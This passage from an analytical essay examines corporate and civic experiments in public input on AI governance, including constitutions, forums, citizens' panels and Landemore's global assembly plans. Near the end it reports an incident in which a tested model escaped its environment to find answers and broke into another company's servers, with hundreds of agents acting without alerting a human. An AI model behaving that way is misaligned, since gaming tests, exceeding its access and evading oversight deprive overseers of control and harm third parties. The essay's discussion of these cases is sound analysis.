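About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and the needs of people with disabilities. On a standard test of stereotypes, the public model was less biased than the standard model in all nine categories, though Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls the overall difference small. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and human raters found them equally helpful. Raters slightly favored the standard model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning 53 of 100 comparisons. When the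 researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model declined to answer.

Landemore cites the experiment as evidence that public input can make a model better. It offers some support for this, because the two models differed only in their constitutions. However, the researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its principles, and they used the same training prompts for both, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake.

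The rule for choosing statements also excluded the questions that people most needed a way to decide. It rejected both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the model received no public guidance on how to weigh these values. Members of an assembly would have had to argue about this. Anthropic described the process as online deliberation, but participants only wrote statements and voted on them separately. Huang and colleagues suggest discussion among participants as a future improvement.

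The public model was a research model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one clause from the public constitution to train a model that it released.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has held a series of public forums using deliberative polling, a method that the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin developed. As Meta describes it, polling firms recruit a representative sample in each country, and participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss the issues by video in groups of eight to ten, question experts and take the survey again. Stanford's automated moderator runs the discussions.

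Meta ran a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people, then held a forum in 2022 where more than 6,300 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023 it held its first forum on generative AI, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A year later, 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user.

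Most participants in the 2023 forum accepted chatbots that seem human or remember past conversations, as long as users are informed. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, reports that opinions moved by as much as 20.5% on some questions. In the 2024 forum, researchers tested the effect of deliberation more carefully. Another 1,033 people answered both surveys without joining the discussions, so the researchers could compare the two groups, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

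Meta's choice of questions limited what participants could tell it. One question in 2024 was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users have control and know what is happening. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI", and connects this to the company's own plans for such products. A forum that first asked what people wanted from AI, if anything, would have provided better evidence for that conclusion.

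Meta credits the forums with only one product change, a tool called mute assist, which came from the virtual reality event. The tool uses automatic speech detection in public virtual spaces. Meta says the forums address long-term questions and may influence many decisions over time. This is plausible, but outsiders would find it hard to check an influence spread across many decisions.

In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal in a forum on AI agents with 503 participants from India and the United States. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were more cautious about medical and financial ones, though safeguards such as final approval by the user made them more open to using agents for those too. Outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials. According to *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, more companies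 were due to join another forum in 2026. The number of companies has grown, but the 2025 forum had less than a tenth as many participants as the forum on virtual reality.

### Belgium's citizens' panel

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, and its Foreign Ministry commissioned a panel of 60 Belgians, chosen by lottery, to discuss AI, a topic the ministry picked. The consultancy Missions Publiques, which had also organized the French climate convention, ran the panel over three weekends in Brussels between February and April.

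Democracy Technologies reported that the panel's task was to help shape a European vision for AI, not to review a particular law. The European Parliament approved the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, in March, before the panel finished. On May 25 the panel's nine key messages went to politicians, companies and a Belgian foundation. One of them, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), was that AI should help people at work without replacing them. Belgium's presidency had only about five weeks left by then, and the other EU governments had not promised to respond.

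Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it mainly served to build support for existing policy. They use "citizenwashing" for a process that appears to involve the public but gives its input no real chance of being considered. They argue that the organizers framed the subject in a way that suited EU policy and large technology companies, and that the panel accordingly favored more investment and public-private partnerships. They also note that consultancies that run such panels have lobbied for more of them.

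Petit and Oleart accept that citizens may agree with a policy, but they object that companies had shaped this one first. Agreement alone cannot show whether the organizers steered the panel or its members simply liked the policy. But the citizens did raise some concerns that EU policy did not sufficiently address, about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, according to a notice from Press Club Brussels. A better test of steering would be to have critics of the industry brief a second panel and compare the results.

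### What the companies did next

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares their choices with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political and sexual content and over criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Spec, because the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences.

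OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. This was a more direct use of public input than in 2023, because it changed a document that OpenAI uses. But participants had to read English and worked separately on prompts the company had selected, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

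Anthropic also ran a much larger consultation in 2025. An AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Landemore says the consultation reached 159 countries in 70 languages in a single week. It included only people who already used Claude, and they talked to a machine instead of one another.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore objects that a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and some outside experts, but not from Claude's tens of millions of users. She makes this objection in an appeal asking the heads of AI companies to open such decisions to the public. It seems fair, since Anthropic had already shown that it could train a model on principles from the public.

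| Trial | Chosen by lottery? | Deliberation or separate answers? | Who set the agenda? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Varied by team | Varied by team | OpenAI; teams could add questions | No |
| Anthropic and Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | No; a survey company's sample, screened for familiarity with AI | Separate statements and votes | The organizers; participants wrote most of the statements | No |
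| Meta forums, 2022–2024 | Representative samples from polling firms | Deliberation in small groups | Meta | No |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Yes | Deliberation over three weekends | Belgian Foreign Ministry | No |
| OpenAI Model Spec study, 2025 | No; English readers | Separate rankings | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic interviews, 2025 | No; Claude users | Separate interviews | Anthropic | No |

### How much power the public received

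"Not binding" can describe many different arrangements. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, distinguish six levels of power that a company or government can hand over. They illustrate the levels with a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

- **L0:** The company writes the rules alone.
- **L1:** A public process makes recommendations. The company decides when to hold it, what to ask and how to interpret the results.
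- **L2:** The public process writes the actual rules. They take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria that it fixed in advance.
- **L3:** The rules are binding, provided that they are feasible and within the agreed subject.
- **L4:** Binding processes start automatically under certain conditions, for example whenever the company is about to release a new model.
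- **L5:** The public also controls when and how these processes take place.

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's AI forums at L1 and say that Anthropic's 2023 experiment arguably reached it too. The Belgian panel and OpenAI's 2025 study also fit L1. OpenAI's 2023 grants are harder to place because they were meant to test methods, not settle any rule. Macron's promise to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter" sounded like L2 or higher, but there was no agreed procedure for changing them, so the government could treat them much like ordinary advice.

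The levels describe how much power has been transferred, not how well the process represents people. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. A company that gave binding power to a badly informed or unrepresentative group could commit itself to a bad decision.

### Temporary groups and lasting ones

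The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han raise a more basic objection. They argue that research on AI and democracy, including research that AI companies fund, concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation and treats citizens as individuals who come together, reason and go home. In their view, people mostly take part in politics as members of lasting groups, such as parties, movements and churches. These groups bargain with one another repeatedly, and the losers of one dispute keep cooperating because they may win the next.

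One example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate over it at first, but patients and donor families gained a place in it. The groups had conflicting interests, and they took a decade to learn to work together and agree on a compromise that most of them could accept.

The corporate trials did little to create lasting ties among participants. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project identified participants only by random numbers, which protected their privacy but gave them no obvious way to find one another afterward. It would have been hard for them to organize and ask why Anthropic did not involve the public in its 2026 constitution. A lasting association of participants, or a role for unions and consumer groups, would make it harder for a company to let its promises lapse.

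But people with money and expertise usually organize first, as the doctors did in the kidney debate, and technology companies are among the best-organized interests. Landemore turned to lotteries partly to reach people whom organized groups overlook. Ten years is also a long time to spend on rules for a technology that changes every few months. Farrell and Han's argument is therefore a better reason to connect assemblies with organized groups than to abandon assemblies.

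### Legitimacy without power

Critics can also accuse companies of citizenwashing, because a company can consult the public and present its decisions as more democratic without giving up any control. OpenAI recognized this danger in 2023, when it listed "participation washing" among the problems that applicants should address. The accusation is strongest when a company chooses the questions, reports answers that suit its plans and names no decision that changed. Meta's forums on AI come close to fitting that description. The accusation is weaker against OpenAI's 2025 study, because OpenAI changed its Model Spec in response and explained why it had not adopted other changes.

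The main defense of non-binding public input is that institutions have to learn how to run these processes before they can safely commit to the results. Ovadya and colleagues argue that taking on too much at once can backfire, and that comparing a company with its past record or its competitors is often more useful than comparing it with an ideal. Companies can also experiment faster than governments. Anthropic's trial gives this defense some support. Early versions of its models were so cautious that they answered "hey" by apologizing for earlier harmful responses, and the team doubted that it could have trained them without close help from the method's developers. A binding promise to release whatever the process produced would have been unwise.

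This is a good reason to begin at L1, but not to stay there. Ovadya and colleagues point out that Anthropic's experiment could have reached L2 if the company had decided beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would accept or reject them. It could still have refused anything unsafe or unworkable, as long as it followed its own rules. By Landemore's account, the January 2026 constitution returned to L0.

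## Landemore's plans for a worldwide public process on AI

Landemore wants the public to have a much larger role in governing AI than any company has offered. In June 2023 she proposed a process that the United Nations would commission. In August 2026 she suggested starting with the AI companies' own chatbots, and a month later she made a proposal about how fast companies and countries should develop AI. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, helped write the 2023 and September 2026 proposals.

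### A global assembly under the UN

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress that the United States needed an agency to regulate AI, like the one it has for drugs. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) pointed out that neither had mentioned the public. They wanted a global assembly to agree on the limits of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then work out policies for their own countries and regions, and online platforms would collect ideas from everyone else.

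The UN would commission the process, because the three thought it was the most likely source of global legitimacy. Others, including leaders in AI and in participatory democracy, would design and run the process. Former members of citizens' assemblies would join the governing body, with a balance between the Global North and South.

Landemore and her co-authors argued that organizers had already tried each part of this plan somewhere. One precedent was the Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022, which combined a multilingual website, several national panels and four European panels of 200 citizens chosen by lottery. The website had 5 million visitors, and 700,000 people took part in events, but most of these people were much less involved than the 800 members of the European panels.

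Another precedent was a global climate assembly that met online as a pilot around the UN climate conference of 2021. Its declaration included seven one-sentence statements, one of which said that governments and people must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. DemocracyNext, which Landemore has advised, treats the assembly as a warning, arguing that global exercises often produce recommendations too broad to carry out and that global institutions cannot enforce them. The local assemblies in the 2023 plan could have supplied the missing detail, but the plan did not cover disagreements between them and its global assembly.

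In a conversation with OpenAI that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang said that even a draw of 10,000 people for the global assembly would leave most of the world uninvited, so everyone else would need other places to take part. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, each person's chance of being invited would be about one in 820,000.

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas also proposed that a citizens' assembly drawn from around the world replace OpenAI's board or sit beside its appointed members, according to a 2024 article from Democracy Without Borders. The board was supposed to control the company for the benefit of humanity, so an assembly that replaced it would have given the public far more power than any of the corporate trials did.

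### Three tiers, starting with chatbots

By August 2026 Landemore feared there was no longer time for the 2023 plan. She was responding to a statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act before AI transformed the economy. The statement gave the public no role. She would still have preferred several years of in-person meetings, but thought only an online consultation would be fast enough.

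She also thought that only the AI companies could run one. OpenAI and Meta had each reported about a billion monthly users for their chatbots, and Google more than 900 million. No government, broadcaster or international body has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. Her plan has three tiers:

1. AI models ask people what they want the technology to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models turn the answers into an interim draft, with separate results for each region.
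2. People discuss the draft with one another online, in real time, with AI facilitators. They correct the draft and replace parts of it.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global citizens' assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

The result would be a global constitution for AI, an idea that Landemore credits to the researcher Michiel Bakker. It would be broader than the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, because it would cover who governs AI as well as how models behave. If AI advanced very quickly, the world would at least have the interim draft; otherwise, the slower tiers would take over.

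Landemore's main precedent for the live discussions is Meta's 2022 forum on virtual reality. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, Gardels, who edits the magazine that published Landemore's essay, adds Engaged California, an AI-assisted platform where the state's residents discuss how AI affects work and society. The platform is a useful test of the method, but a state agency runs it and one government can act on the results, which would not be true of a worldwide discussion.

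In the 2023 plan, the UN would start the process, and AI leaders would be one group of stakeholders in it. In the current plan, AI companies would start the process, and the UN would convene the final assembly so that the companies don't end up owning it.

### Who would answer, and who would summarize

A billion users is about 12% of the world's population. In her earlier paper on mass deliberation, Landemore suggested involving 10 to 15%, but she assumed they would be chosen by lottery. Chatbot users are self-selected, and including more of them does not make them more typical. Suppose 70% of users want companies to offer AI companions, but only 40% of other people do. World opinion would then be about 44% in favor, but the consultation would show 70% support whether a million users answered or all of them did.

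Landemore accepts that such a document would have limited legitimacy, but argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected the exclusion rather than discard the constitutions. This is a reason to publish an imperfect draft, provided someone corrects it later. Women won the vote through campaigns that lasted generations. People who do not use chatbots would depend on the third-tier assemblies to correct the draft, and those assemblies need public money and official backing. Landemore herself says no government is moving fast enough to act alone.

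The summaries might also favor some cultures over others. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 leading AI models with answers to the World Values Survey from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. The models also showed less moral diversity than people do. Landemore warns that a constitution written by such models could reflect "one narrow cultural corner".

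A model's answers to a survey are only indirect evidence of how it would summarize other people's answers. The Habermas Machine, for example, gave minority opinions at least their proportionate weight in its statements, though this was shown only in small British groups. Landemore's main safeguards are the regional results and the human discussions that follow. She also suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements. The debate would expose one model's quirks but not a bias that all the models shared. A better check would be to ask random samples of participants in each region whether the summary matched what they had said.

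Landemore is less specific about how to control the companies. She suggests questions for the consultation but does not say who would decide the final wording, or whether outsiders would see the answers before the models summarized them. Meta's forums showed how much a company can limit the public's answers by choosing the questions. An independent body could write the questions and publish the anonymized answers while the companies supplied only the software. Without a safeguard like this, the first tier would be another advisory process that the companies controlled, but a much larger one.

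### A constitution without a court

Landemore compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained influence over decades. Governments and campaigners would cite the constitution, and anyone who ignored it would harm their own reputation. Countries or companies that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and to favorable deals on chips and computing power.

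These penalties would work best against countries that depend on others for chips. They would be much weaker against the United States and its largest AI companies, which most need restraining. Shutting a reckless developer out of safety research could even make its systems more dangerous.

The timing is also a problem. The UN adopted the Declaration in 1948, but the two main treaties that turned it into binding law did not come into force until 1976. Landemore wants a draft within months because there may be very little time. If time is that short, the document will not have decades to gain influence. She concedes that many countries violate the Declaration daily, but argues that a shared norm gives governments and campaigners something to organize around, which they now lack. That seems right, but it makes the constitution a starting point for binding rules and a poor substitute for them.

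Governments might ignore the process. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration still rejected calls for a slowdown. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another poll in which 63% of Americans favored pausing AI development and data center construction until safeguards were in place. Another finding that people want limits would therefore add little, but deliberation could show which limits people would accept after considering the drawbacks.

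### The race as a stag hunt

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models. He promised independent evaluators lasting access to Anthropic's systems, similar to an employee's. Altman made the same promise within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked Washington to support an international slowdown.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang argue that AI companies cannot simply agree to slow down because they are in two linked races, one among the labs and one between the United States and China. American labs and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

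Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, which game theorists take from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. Everyone would rather have a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will leave too.

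The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Two countries each choose whether to pace AI development or race, and the table gives the payoff to the first country.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First country paces | 4 | 0 |
| First country races | 3 | 2 |

Pacing is better, by 4 to 3, if the rival is sure to pace, but racing is better, by 2 to 0, if the rival is sure to race. If the rival paces with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Even a country that wanted a shared slowdown would race if it thought its rival was only 60% likely to join.

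Trust is harder with more players. If a lab has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the slowdown, each rival would have to be a little over 92% likely to pace for there to be a two-thirds chance that all five do.

Each side in a stag hunt will cooperate if it has good reason to expect the others to keep their word. Landemore and Tang therefore think the world could slow AI development without a global authority to enforce it. But their argument depends on the payoff from racing while the rival paces. If that payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, by 5 to 4 if the rival paces and by 2 to 0 if it races. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a side would do better to race even if it trusted its rival completely.

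Landemore and Tang believe that racing alone is worth less than a shared slowdown because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. If a safe lead in the example is worth 5 and a catastrophe is worth 0, a 20% chance of catastrophe lowers the average value of racing alone to 4, the same as pacing together. A government that thinks the risk is higher faces a stag hunt, while one that thinks it is lower faces a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrix quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that Trump puts a high value on racing alone.

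Inspections could still help if they exposed a racing country early, because a short lead is worth less than a long one. Binding rules could further reduce the gain from racing. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, compares this to protecting the ozone layer, where investors forced companies to change their refrigerants only after the Montreal Protocol set a deadline for the old ones. The example fits a prisoner's dilemma better than a stag hunt, because the treaty changed what companies stood to gain as well as what they expected others to do.

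A slowdown could exempt some uses of AI. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang told a Japanese broadcaster that known and safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power should move to them from systems people do not understand.

### A witness that both sides trust

Landemore and Tang say that a slowdown needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators could provide some of the verification. But the labs engage them and set the risk limits they apply, so their reports would not reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

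It would be difficult to keep the assembly independent of governments. Organizers would need the Chinese government's permission to hold a lottery in China, and the Chinese members would have to go home afterward. An assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's population would have about 170 members from China and 40 from the United States. Even an assembly that representative might not convince the two governments that matter most. The US government might suspect that China was pressuring the Chinese members, and the Chinese government might distrust Western organizers and experts.

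The members also could not inspect an AI system themselves, so if evaluators missed a secret training run, the assembly would miss it too. The assembly could be more useful in deciding who appoints the evaluators, what they must publish and how much risk is acceptable, because the labs have a conflict of interest on these questions.

### What an assembly is competent to decide

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August 2026 post by Xiyue on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction. In Xiyue's view, an assembly is suited to stating the public's values and deciding how much risk is acceptable. It can also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is little time to deliberate, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Experts should find the technical cause of an incident.

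In one incident that Tang describes, a model being tested at OpenAI escaped its test environment to find the answers and broke into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of agents worked together, and none alerted a human. In a case like this, lay members could decide beforehand when officials may order a company to stop such tests, and judge afterward whether the company had told the public soon enough, though they could not be expected to work out how the agents escaped.

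In practice, values and facts are harder to separate. Whether to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical progress is a question of values, but the members could decide differently if the chance were 10%. Experts disagree on the size of the risk, which is a technical question, so the members would have to judge which experts to believe. Landemore's August plan largely avoids this difficulty because its question, what AI is for, takes no technical training to answer. Decisions about the pace of development depend much more on disputed estimates of risk.

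Giving lay members a narrower task is another way to deal with the shortage of expertise. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 people from across the United States who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates rather than write their own. Choosing between finished texts is easier than drafting one, and members could ask experts to explain the differences. But AI experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, and the frontier labs would supply some of the candidates. If every candidate left out a rule the public wanted, the council could not add it.

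### Steps toward a citizens' track at the UN

Other organizations have been working on the UN part of the plan. According to Democracy Without Borders, supporters hoped to launch a permanent global citizens' assembly at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out five ways to involve the public in governing AI. One was a global assembly chosen by lottery, with community assemblies that people could organize themselves. Another was to hold regional panels before international summits and send members of the public as delegates. The community assemblies would let people take part without an invitation, as Tang wanted, though their members would again be volunteers.

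Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and an organization called the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper, held events in Geneva and recommended practical steps for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. By September it was designing the community assemblies.

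The campaign's approach is closer to Landemore's 2023 plan than to her August 2026 one, because it begins with communities and the UN instead of the AI companies. It is likely to be slower, and it has far less reach than a chatbot with a billion users. But it could let people help choose the questions before a company does. It would still need the UN to give the assemblies an official role, and governments to respond to their recommendations.
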